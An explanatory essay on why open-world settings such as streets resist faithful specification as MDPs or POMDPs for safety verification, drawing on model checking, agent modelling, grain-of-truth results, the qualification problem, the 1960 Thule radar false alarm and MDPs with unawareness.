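# Why open-world environments resist formal specification as an MDP or POMDP

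## What an MDP or POMDP asks its author to write down

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose responses are partly random. Roboticists use MDPs for planning, and researchers use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. An engineer who wants to prove that an agent is safe also needs a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings. For agents that act under uncertainty, this description is often an MDP or, if the agent's sensors are imperfect, a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write an adequate description of a city street, a hospital ward or any other place full of people, and the disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what goes into the model.

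### The parts of an MDP

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states of the world, a set of actions open to the agent, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function gives the expected immediate reward for each action in each state. Rewards matter for planning and training, but a safety proof can leave them out. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case a table that assigns one action to every state.

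The transition probabilities for each state and action sum to 1, which leaves no probability for an event outside the list of states, so that list has to be complete. It can be infinite if the author has a rule that generates it. The list of actions has to cover everything the agent can do. The transition function holds one number for each combination of state, action and next state, and these numbers are the same at every step. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues call the requirement to know them precisely "often prohibitive in practice". The survey covers a relaxed kind of MDP in which the author gives a set of possible values instead of a single number.

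The model also assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that matters for the future. If a near miss last week makes a pedestrian wary today, today's state must include the near miss. Sutton and Barto also count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, and the author has to model them as well as the street.

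One of their examples shows how little an MDP can contain. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office, and the model has two states, battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. All uncertainty about the battery is captured by two probabilities, the chance that a search begun on a high charge ends on a high charge and the chance that a search begun on a low charge does not run the battery flat. The model omits the office's people, doors and stairs, which is fine for deciding when to recharge but makes it useless for predicting whether the robot will trip somebody.

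### What partial observation adds

In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. A POMDP drops that assumption and adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation for each action and resulting state. The author therefore has to list every reading the sensors can produce, including rare and misleading ones, and specify how often each occurs in each state.

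Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state in the model. After each action, it applies the transition function to the old belief, multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the latest observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells with the goal in the third. The other three cells look alike, and the agent starts out equally likely to be in any of them. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. After the agent tries to move east once and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.1 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After a second attempt, again without seeing the goal, its belief in the fourth cell rises to 0.736.

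The method can handle a great deal of uncertainty, but only about which listed state is the true one. An office robot in the same paper may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but it cannot represent the possibility that the building has a floor missing from its map. Kaelbling and colleagues give their planner a "complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Even with such a model, planning in a POMDP is very hard to compute, and it is undecidable when the number of steps has no limit. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) distinguishes planning, which computes the best policy from complete knowledge of the MDP, from reinforcement learning, which works by interaction. Verification belongs with planning because a proof also starts from a model.

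### Verification relative to a model

Verification means proving that a system meets a stated property relative to a model of its environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the environment and the property Φ. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the system violates Φ. A yes means that S satisfies Φ in E, and this result applies to the real environment only as far as E matches it in the respects relevant to Φ. For an agent with a fixed policy, S is the policy, E is the MDP, and Φ is the safety specification, which states precisely what the agent must not do, or may do only with a stated small probability.

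An MDP leaves the agent's choices open, so the probability of an accident has no single value until a policy is fixed. A policy π supplies an action π(s) for every state, which gives each state exactly one distribution over next states, T(s, π(s), s′). The MDP then becomes a Markov chain, a random process without choices, and the probability of ever reaching a failure state follows from a set of linear equations. This probability is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any state from which failure can't be reached. In every other state, it is the average of the possible next states' failure probabilities, weighted by how likely each next state is. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, build the chain and solve the equations numerically.

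A small example, to which later sections return, shows all of this at once. A delivery robot crosses a footpath on every trip. Its author writes down four states: clear, person near, collision and finished. The robot can drive on or slow down, and its policy is to slow down when a person is near. Under that policy the Markov chain has these transitions:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| clear | person near | 0.1 |
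| clear | finished | 0.9 |
| person near | collision | 0.01 |
| person near | finished | 0.99 |

A trip that starts in "clear" ends in a collision only if a person comes near and the robot then hits that person. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which meets the requirement of at most 0.002 per trip.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are questionable. The author has assumed that people come near equally often at midnight and when a school lets out, that one state can represent both an adult standing still and a child running, and that only people ever get in the robot's way. If people in fact come near on three trips in ten and the rest of the model is right, the true collision probability is 0.003 and the robot breaks its requirement, even though the proof contains no mistake.

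The same procedure works for policies far more complicated than this one. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a language model as the policy. The tool turns each state into a written prompt, reads an action from the reply, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this until it has covered every state the policy can reach. Storm then computes the probability of failure. On a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, four of the five small language models fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The method doesn't require understanding how a language model works internally, but the user must supply a complete MDP, and the tool assumes the Markov property.

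A later experiment shows how much a verification result depends on the MDP. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks directly and checked the resulting policies with Storm. His introductory example of a requirement, that a robot may collide with probability at most 0.01, has the same form as the one for the footpath. One test environment is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to refuel between jobs. All six networks written for two jobs completed them with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks in a model with three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Those two failed in states that come after the second job, which the two-job check did not cover. This gap was easy to close because Gross could write the longer model and run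 the check again. A short program in PRISM's modelling language generates all 16,496 states of the largest environment in the study.

### Where the environment has a written interface

Probabilistic model checking has long been used on more than toy grids. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, survey 25 years of applications, including airbags, pacemakers, satellites and the Bluetooth protocol, whose models had more than ten billion states. Formal verification without probabilities has been used for even longer. Seshia and colleagues name two of its standard successes: cache coherence protocols, which keep the copies of data held by several processors consistent, and device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. Both, they say, have a well-defined interface between system and environment. The processors around a cache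 can send only the kinds of request that the chip's designers provided for, and a driver communicates with the operating system through a published set of function calls. As *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* explains, such interfaces come with usage rules that every program using them must satisfy, so the verifier already has part of the property to formalise.

Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier includes a model of such an environment. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a C program with two parts. One part imitates the operating system as it starts the driver and calls it in various ways. The other replaces each system function that the driver might call with a short stand-in. For example, the stand-in for a function that allocates a hardware channel returns either "success" or "insufficient resources", and the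 analysis follows both possibilities at every call. The model is nondeterministic, meaning that it leaves open which of several behaviours occurs and assigns them no probabilities, so a proof must cover them all. The verifier needs no information about why the system runs short of resources, or how often. The properties it checks are also narrow. To check that a driver takes and releases a lock in strict alternation, the tool has to track little more than whether the lock is held, even in a driver of 100,000 lines.

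Even under these conditions, Ball and colleagues spent several years refining their rules and their environment model. Of the error reports they investigated with the drivers' developers, 75 to 80 per cent were real errors, and every false one came from an inaccuracy in the rules or the environment model. Microsoft (2016) later reported a false-alarm rate of under 4 per cent on real drivers. A modelling error that causes a false alarm is easier to notice than a behaviour missing from the model, which produces no report. A developer who reads a false alarm can see that the operating system never behaves that way. Microsoft had also written the operating system, so its engineers could look up what a function really does.

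No such reference exists for pedestrians. Kwiatkowska and colleagues observe that robots often work in uncertain and changing surroundings because of humans, unknown obstacles and unreliable sensors. Seshia and colleagues think that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model needs, let alone all the possible behaviours. Such an environment is an open world, meaning that its relevant objects, agents and events cannot all be listed in advance. A model there has to meet the same standard as for a driver. It is faithful if its predictions hold in the real environment for every behaviour that matters to the property being proved, and it can leave out the rest. The two-state office is faithful enough for deciding when to recharge, and the footpath model would be faithful if its four states and four numbers were right about collisions.

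The disputed thesis is that nobody can write a faithful model of the open worlds where people want to deploy agents, because these worlds contain people, other agents, events nobody listed, and changes the agent itself causes. If that is right, the amount of computation verification takes is a secondary concern. Some opponents answer that a model always exists and that a system can learn it. Others think it is enough to have a cautious model that allows for more than can really happen. Still others would restrict the environment until a model fits.

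## The case that no faithful model exists: people and other agents

In the footpath model, a single collision probability of 0.01 represents everything a pedestrian might do once the robot has slowed down. The transition function doesn't represent human decisions separately, so whatever the person wants, notices or remembers has to be included in probabilities like this one. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of an agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action. The case against faithful models starts from the assumptions that every such function makes about the person.

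### Writing a person into the transition function

The simplest way to model a pedestrian is to record many encounters, note what people did in each situation, and use the frequencies as probabilities. This produces what Albrecht and Stone call a "Markovian" agent, whose choice depends only on the latest observation. Its behaviour is also fixed, so frequencies counted in March must still hold in September.

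Even a perfect count of past encounters can give the wrong probability when the robot meets the same person twice. Suppose that nine in ten people on the footpath are attentive and step in front of the robot in 1 encounter in 1,000, while the tenth is looking at a phone and does so in 91 encounters in 1,000. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, which is the right probability for one encounter with a stranger. But if the robot meets someone who stepped out earlier, the probability that they do so again is (0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091²) / 0.01, or about 0.083. The fixed number is too low by a factor of eight because the first encounter is evidence that the person is distracted, and the state does not record it. Designers usually fix this by adding the kind of person to the state. Since the robot can't observe it directly, the model becomes a POMDP, and the robot updates a belief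 about each person as it watches them, but someone still has to list the kinds of people.

A model can derive people's behaviour from their goals instead of listing what they do in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses recordings of someone's behaviour to search for a reward function that would make that behaviour a sensible choice. The designer picks the features, such as the time a pedestrian needs to cross and the distance to the nearest vehicle, and the program fits a weight to each. The model assumes that people mostly choose actions with a high weighted total and sometimes make mistakes, so it can give a probability for every action, even in situations nobody recorded. If goals differ from person to person, each person's goal becomes a hidden part of the state.

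Seshia and colleagues object that the accuracy of the learned reward depends on how much the hand-coded features can express and on the amount and quality of the data. More data does not always help. At a crossing where cars pass only while the pedestrian signal is red, people wait on red and walk on green. A reward for obeying the signal and a reward for keeping away from cars both explain this behavior, and no number of recordings from that crossing can distinguish them. Yet the two rewards predict opposite behavior if the signal sticks on green while a car approaches. The problem is worse if the designer has left out the factor that actually motivated people. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when the relevant factors are unknown and the method can't reconstruct them from the history.

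*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a recent model of this family. It gives each simulated road user hidden weights for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, and infers them from a recorded trajectory. Every second of driving provides information about speed, but collisions and near misses are rare, so the inferred safety weight rests mostly on the prior assumption. This is a serious weakness for a safety proof, which would need that weight to be accurate. In the experiments, the simulated drivers also responded much more strongly to changes in the speed and acceleration weights than to changes in the safety weight. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the weights recover what a road user actually wants.

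Someone who trusts neither frequencies nor goals to predict what a person will do can make the proof cover every possible behaviour, an approach that a later section examines. Seshia and colleagues expect this to fail in rush-hour traffic. If a neighbouring car may do anything, it may swerve into the agent's lane at any moment, so the verifier would report many unrealistic accidents. This objection holds even if all the relevant variables have been identified, which they doubt. A probabilistic model has to cope with variation in human behaviour and flaws in the data. They don't consider modelling people hopeless, and their earlier work includes driver models built from experiments in driving simulators. But they want guarantees about how accurately such models predict behaviour, and they want the models to represent uncertainty in their learned parameters.

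### Simulated road users against recorded ones

The self-driving car company Waymo runs a public benchmark, described in its *Sim Agents* paper, that measures how realistically programs simulate road users. A program receives a map and one second of recorded movement of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene, and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The simulated distribution can't be compared with the true one, because only one real continuation was recorded. The benchmark instead estimates how probable that continuation is given the 32 simulated ones. For speed, it builds a histogram of each road user's 32 simulated speeds at each moment and reads off the probability of the recorded speed. It does the same for acceleration, collisions, distance to the nearest object, leaving the road, running a red light and several other features. A weighted mean of the results gives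 a realism score between 0 and 1.

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open. The leading scores are almost equal. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for a simulator that learns from laser scans of the street as well as recorded trajectories. *RLFTSim* (2026) reports 0.7867 for a simulator tuned by reinforcement learning on the score itself, though *AutoWorld* lists the same system at 0.7857. SMART-R1, another simulator tuned on the score, led the leaderboard when Pei, Shi and Shen submitted it (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025). Lu and colleagues give the scores for the two ends of the scale.

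| Simulated road users | Realism score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| All keep a constant velocity | 0.3985 | Lu and colleagues |
| Hidden weights for safety, speed and so on | 0.7145 | Lu and colleagues |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 | Lu and colleagues |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | Pourkeshavarz and colleagues |
| The recorded futures themselves | 0.8330 | Lu and colleagues |

The recorded futures score 0.8330, which is the practical ceiling, and SMART-R1 covers 89 per cent of the distance from the constant-velocity model to that ceiling. Hand-written rules do worse than the leading learned models. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives the rule-based simulator SUMO a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version of the metric. These results are evidence against the view that human behaviour in traffic cannot be modelled.

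They are much weaker evidence that a safety proof could rest on such a model. The score is an average over ordinary traffic, so rare behaviour hardly affects it. Waymo's training set contains about 487,000 scenes of 9.1 seconds each, or some 1,200 hours, so something that people do once in 10,000 hours is probably missing from it. A good score doesn't imply safe driving either. In a comparison in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score (0.755) collided more often and completed fewer tasks than drivers that had learned mainly by practising against copies of themselves (0.725). *RLFTSim* also acknowledges that the top scores may be close together partly because of flaws in the metric.

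Waymo also excludes from the test any road user who enters the scene after the first simulated step, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Each simulation lasts only eight seconds, while a proof about a whole trip must cover a much longer period. Pei and colleagues explain that small prediction errors accumulate when a simulator has to continue from its own output.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also ran a test closer to a verifier's situation. On nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving, an independent planning program drove one car while AutoWorld controlled the surrounding traffic. The car's collision rate with that traffic was 10.5 per cent with a rule-based planner and 13.1 per cent with a learned one, compared with 34.5 and 38.3 per cent in a rival simulator, Nexus. Real drivers collide far less often than even AutoWorld's rates. The simulator's own errors would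 be too large to check a requirement such as the footpath's limit of 0.002 per trip.

### Other agents that learn

Recordings preserve people as they were on the day, whereas some of the agents that share a street with a robot change while it works there. Suppose a second company sends its own delivery robot, B, down the same footpath. From the point of view of the first robot, A, the second is part of the environment. Write π_B(b | s) for the probability that B takes action b in state s, and T(s, a, b, s′) for the way the world responds to both robots' actions. The transition function in A's MDP is then

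T_A(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · T(s, a, b, s′).

Suppose the two robots reach a narrow gap, A drives on, and they collide unless B gives way. If B gives way nine times in ten, the collision probability for this state and action is 0.1. B then learns that it delivers faster when it gives way less often, and a month later it gives way only half the time. The collision probability for the same state and action is now 0.5, but an MDP can include only one of these values. Researchers call an environment whose transition probabilities change over time non-stationary. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour to avoid this complication, and that more recent ones allow for some adaptation.

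Enlarging the state can restore the Markov property, as it did for the distracted pedestrian. Here the state must include B's policy, or the memory from which B's learning algorithm computes it. If B only counts how often A has braked, a few numbers are enough. But if B predicts A with a model of its own, the state must also include that model. B's model of A must then include A's model of B, and so on without end, a regress that Albrecht and Stone quote in its familiar form, "I believe that you believe that I believe..."

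The regress is more serious for A than for an outside verifier. A has to hold the model in its own memory, where it does not fit. A verifier who has both robots' programs can use the joint contents of the two memories as the state. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version: if the other players' strategies and the rules of the game are computable, a single program can simulate all of them together. For robots with published code, then, the obstacle is the size of the model. But a verifier rarely has the source code of a competitor's robot, and pedestrians have no source code, so the verifier has to infer a model of such agents from their behaviour. Albrecht and Stone report that this learning problem is NP-complete even when the other agent is a deterministic machine with finitely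 many internal states, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed in 2005 to cut the regress at a chosen depth. In their interactive POMDP, the hidden state combines the physical world with a model of the other agent, including its beliefs, sensors and rewards. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent about level-1 agents, and so on. The method solves the level-0 problems first, uses the resulting policies as predictions in the level-1 problems, and works upwards. With M candidate models of the other agent at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. Ten candidates and three levels require solving about 1,000 POMDPs, each of which is already hard to solve.

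The cut makes the model finite by assuming that the other agent reasons less deeply. At the narrow gap, a level-1 A models B as a machine that treats A as noise. If B reasons about A, A's model cannot represent B. A can move up to level 2, but this helps only as long as B does not also move up.

### The grain of truth

A could also consider many policies for B at once. A Bayesian agent does this by giving each policy a prior probability and updating it after every observation, just as a POMDP agent updates its belief state. Updating cannot raise a probability of zero. The prior contains a grain of truth if it gives B's true policy a positive probability, however small.

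*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a core result of Bayesian prediction: an agent's total prediction loss has an upper bound proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment. The bound is finite only if the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning w > 0. The environment does not have to be stationary, so the result also covers an opponent that learns, provided its way of learning is among the agent's hypotheses. Whether A's prior can contain a grain of truth is a harder question, because B's best policy may depend on A's policy, which in turn depends on A's hypotheses.

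The simplest example of this is matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose A has two hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.5: B shows heads with probability 0.7 in every round, or B shows heads with probability 0.3 in every round. A shows whichever side it thinks B is more likely to show, and shows heads if both are equally likely. B has worked out A's rule and plays its best response, which is always to show the opposite side from A.

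| Round | A's belief in the 0.7 hypothesis | A's probability for heads | A shows | B shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | heads | tails |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.42 | tails | heads |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | heads | tails |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.42 | tails | heads |

A loses every round, and its beliefs cycle forever. An observer can see that B alternates, so A's designer adds a third hypothesis, that B alternates starting with tails, and gives each of the three a prior of 1/3. A's probability for heads in the first round falls to (0.7 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 1/3, so A shows tails. B again does the opposite and shows heads, which rules out the new hypothesis, and A keeps losing.

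A longer list does not help either. Suppose that B's actual sequence of moves is on A's list with prior probability w > 0. That hypothesis predicts every move with certainty, so the probability A gives to the whole sequence of moves so far is always at least w. But in each round B shows a side to which A gave a probability of at most 1/2, so after n rounds that probability is at most (1/2)ⁿ. If w = 0.01, this is a contradiction by round seven, because (1/2)⁷ = 1/128 is less than 0.01. Any other positive w also leads to a contradiction after enough rounds, so B's sequence can't be on any list A uses.

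A could toss a coin, and B could then do no better than break even on average. Tossing the coin is also a best response if A thinks heads and tails are exactly equally likely. But Bayesian reasoning does not require A to randomise even then, and most priors would not lead A to exactly equal odds.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) summarises a result that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993. Suppose players in an infinitely repeated game have a grain of truth, meaning they give positive prior probability to one another's actual policies. If each also responds optimally to its beliefs, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone. Leike and colleagues illustrate the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but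 each is tempted to defect. Each player considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any prior over these policies is a policy of the same kind, so the players have a grain of truth. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts the best response outside the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models.

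Two negative results show that the difficulty goes beyond toy examples. Nachbar proved in 1997 that, in many repeated games, no class of policies can be varied enough in certain natural ways, be learnable for both players and also contain the players' own best responses. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that, in games similar to matching pennies where the players are unsure of each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players can fail to learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Each player acts on its prediction, and the other sees the action and adjusts, which makes the prediction wrong.

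These theorems apply better to some of the agents around a deployed robot than to others. A thief who studies the robot in order to stop it is playing something like matching pennies, and two companies' robots competing for the same stretch of kerb may be too. Most pedestrians have no interest in being unpredictable and want to avoid a collision as much as the robot's owner does. Unlisted motives and scarce data on rare behaviour are more serious objections to a model of these pedestrians than the grain-of-truth problem is.

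### A solution and its cost in computability

Leike and colleagues solved the problem in 2016 by allowing randomness exactly where matching pennies requires it. Their construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output. This could create a paradox, since a program could ask the oracle which of its two outputs is more likely and then produce the other one, as B does to A. The oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. In this case it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the program produces each output half the time and its behavior is consistent with the oracle's answers.

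With the oracle, one can define a class that contains every computable policy and the optimal policies of Bayesian agents who reason about that same class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the result that such an agent has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

A grain of truth still does not guarantee good behaviour when the agent must learn the rules of the environment as well. If one wrong move can do permanent damage, a Bayesian agent avoids the moves it believes to be dangerous and may never discover that it was mistaken. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. When all the agents do this, they converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable environment.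 The method works because the agents explore, which may be undesirable when a machine operates among people.

The larger problem is that no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that one is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that converge to the right one, but no one can tell at any point how close the current answer is. A verifier who has to show that a collision probability is below 0.002 cannot use an estimate whose error is unknown.

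Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, later found that the paper had not correctly formulated and proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it had focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling. They supplied the proof for Bayesian players in a known repeated game, but the strategies are still only limit-computable. The players must also share one oracle, because it selects a single consistent set of mutual beliefs for all of them. Rival manufacturers might conceivably agree on a common approximation of the oracle for their robots, but nearby pedestrians would not be using it.

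## The case that no faithful model exists: states nobody listed

The footpath model has no state for a loose dog, a burst water pipe or a street parade. More counting will correct a wrong probability for "person near", but it can't give a probability to a state that is missing from the table. The proof treats such a state as impossible. The argument that no such list of states is ever complete arose separately in statistics, logic-based artificial intelligence and the study of program correctness.

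### Small worlds and the rowboat

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A decision maker lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, works out what each act would lead to in each state, and picks the act with the highest expected value. A POMDP planner does much the same with its belief state. Savage restricted the theory to what he called small worlds, and *Making decisions in large worlds* explains this restriction with two proverbs he quoted. In a small world, you can always "look before you leap". In a large world, some bridges cannot be crossed until you come to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world, while modern Bayesians treat it as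 the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

John McCarthy ran into the same limit in logic. He wanted a program to deduce what to do from general facts about the world, such as when a rowboat will get someone across a river. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list of conditions grows, somebody can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980).

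He illustrated it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The usual formal version describes each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, and it has a solution in eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines someone who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, this person proposes a helicopter. When shown the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's text doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, and the three numbers cannot represent them.

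McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a formal rule for jumping to the conclusion that the only relevant things are those whose existence follows from the known facts. In his simplest example, the rule takes the facts that A, B and C are blocks and concludes that there are no other blocks. If D turns out to be a block too, that conclusion must be withdrawn, whereas a valid proof in ordinary deduction stays valid when someone adds a premise. Someone who specifies an MDP makes a similar jump, usually without writing it down, from "these are the states I thought of" to "these are the states". Everything after that is deduced from a conjecture that a single new fact can overturn. McCarthy himself treated the jump as a rule of inference in a puzzle but only as a "rule of conjecture" at a real river.

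Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested that probabilities would solve the problem, since a bridge or a sea monster is merely improbable. He replied that people settle on the normal picture of the situation before they consider such possibilities. They usually have no sample space (the list of outcomes over which probabilities are defined) that includes a sea monster. An MDP has the same weakness, because whoever writes it can assign probabilities only to outcomes already listed.

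### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet attack. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof of the warning program's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, the program can match the specification and both can be wrong about moonrise. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He argued that they had a precise theory of how programs relate to models but none of how models relate to the world. Simulation doesn't supply the missing theory, because a simulated world is itself built from a model.

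Smith's refrigerator example shows how long the list gets even for a simple machine. A buyer might specify an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a maximum power of 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet this specification with a refrigerator that flings projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens. The buyer also has to describe how people will use the machine, since no refrigerator keeps its temperature if the owner unplugs it or runs a toaster inside. These conditions of use correspond to the environment model E in a verification problem.

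Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, weakens the case for blaming the moon's false alarm on careless designers, even though the moon rises on a published timetable. The 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, so the planners had considered what else a radar might detect in the sky. The Thule site began initial operation on 1 October 1960, and four days later the moon set off the highest alarm level. Engineers devised a permanent fix, but false reports then came from vehicles near the radar reflectors and from test equipment, and later from satellites and their fragments, which required another modification in July 1961. Each time, the engineers learned of the problem from the alarms. Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith, likewise mentions subtle computer failures "that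 only experience alerted us to".

Smith credits the escape to common sense, given that international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. Ray instead says that the staff treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no points of impact. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also says that people quickly understood the warning was false. Smith's version makes the episode sound closer to disaster than it probably was, though his point about the model doesn't depend on that.

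A more serious objection is that Smith's argument can seem to count against every model, since he grants that all models leave things out. A faithful model may omit anything that has no bearing on the property, and the moon, for example, is irrelevant to nearly every program. But the modeler has to judge which omissions are harmless, and can judge only those that come to mind. Smith was more hopeful about "systematic domains" such as warehouse inventories, where people have defined the objects and their relations in advance. Device drivers fit that description well because they have published interfaces.

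### MDPs with unawareness

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) formalize the problem of an incomplete list in *MDPs with Unawareness*. Their agent operates in an ordinary MDP but starts out aware of only some of its states and actions. It has one extra action, explore, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal an action the agent did not know about. They say unknown states cause no major problem for a learner, because when a known action leads to an unfamiliar state, the agent can add that state and continue with standard methods. Unknown actions are harder, because an agent cannot try something it is not aware of. For example, designers can program a humanoid robot, which may have more than 20 degrees of freedom, to walk on a level floor without being able to list every useful sequence of movements for uneven rocks.

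The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th attempt at exploring a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and the first t − 1 attempts found nothing. It may rise with t, as when someone searches the small surface of a phone for the power button. It stays constant if each attempt is a random test. It may fall if each failure makes success look less likely, as in the search for a mathematical proof. More undiscovered actions never make discovery harder, so the critical case is D(1, t), when only one action remains undiscovered.

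The agent's aim is to play near-optimally. For any margin ε and failure probability δ, it should eventually earn an average reward within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Whether it can do so depends on the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts:

- If D(1, t) is below 1 for every t and the infinite sum is finite, near-optimal play is impossible.
- If the sum over the first T attempts is at least m₁ ln T + m₂, for constants m₁ > 0 and m₂, the agent can learn in polynomial time.
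- If the sum is only at least m₁ ln(ln T + 1) + m₂, the agent can still learn, but the guarantee is exponential time. When the sum really grows that slowly, no algorithm can avoid exponential time.

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) restates the impossibility condition in the same form. (It needs a hidden action that would raise the agent's reward, and for an MDP with a single state the sum uses the actual number of hidden actions instead of 1.)

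The reason is short. The chance that T attempts all fail is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, t), and this product is at most e raised to minus the sum. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of missing the action shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the chance of missing it never falls below some positive number. The learning algorithm of Halpern and colleagues, URMAX, therefore explores each state until the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states. With four states and δ = 0.01, the target is about 7.38. The number of attempts this takes varies enormously with D:

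| D(1, t) | Attempts needed in each state | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 738 | polynomial |
| 1/(t + 1) | about 2,440 | polynomial |
| 1/((t + 1) ln(t + 1)) | about 10³¹⁴ | exponential |
| 1/(t + 1)² | no number is enough | impossible |

The last row is Halpern and colleagues' own example. The chance that t attempts all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.545 after ten and 0.5005 after a thousand, and always stays above one half. The agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what its reward is, but this knowledge does not help it find the action.

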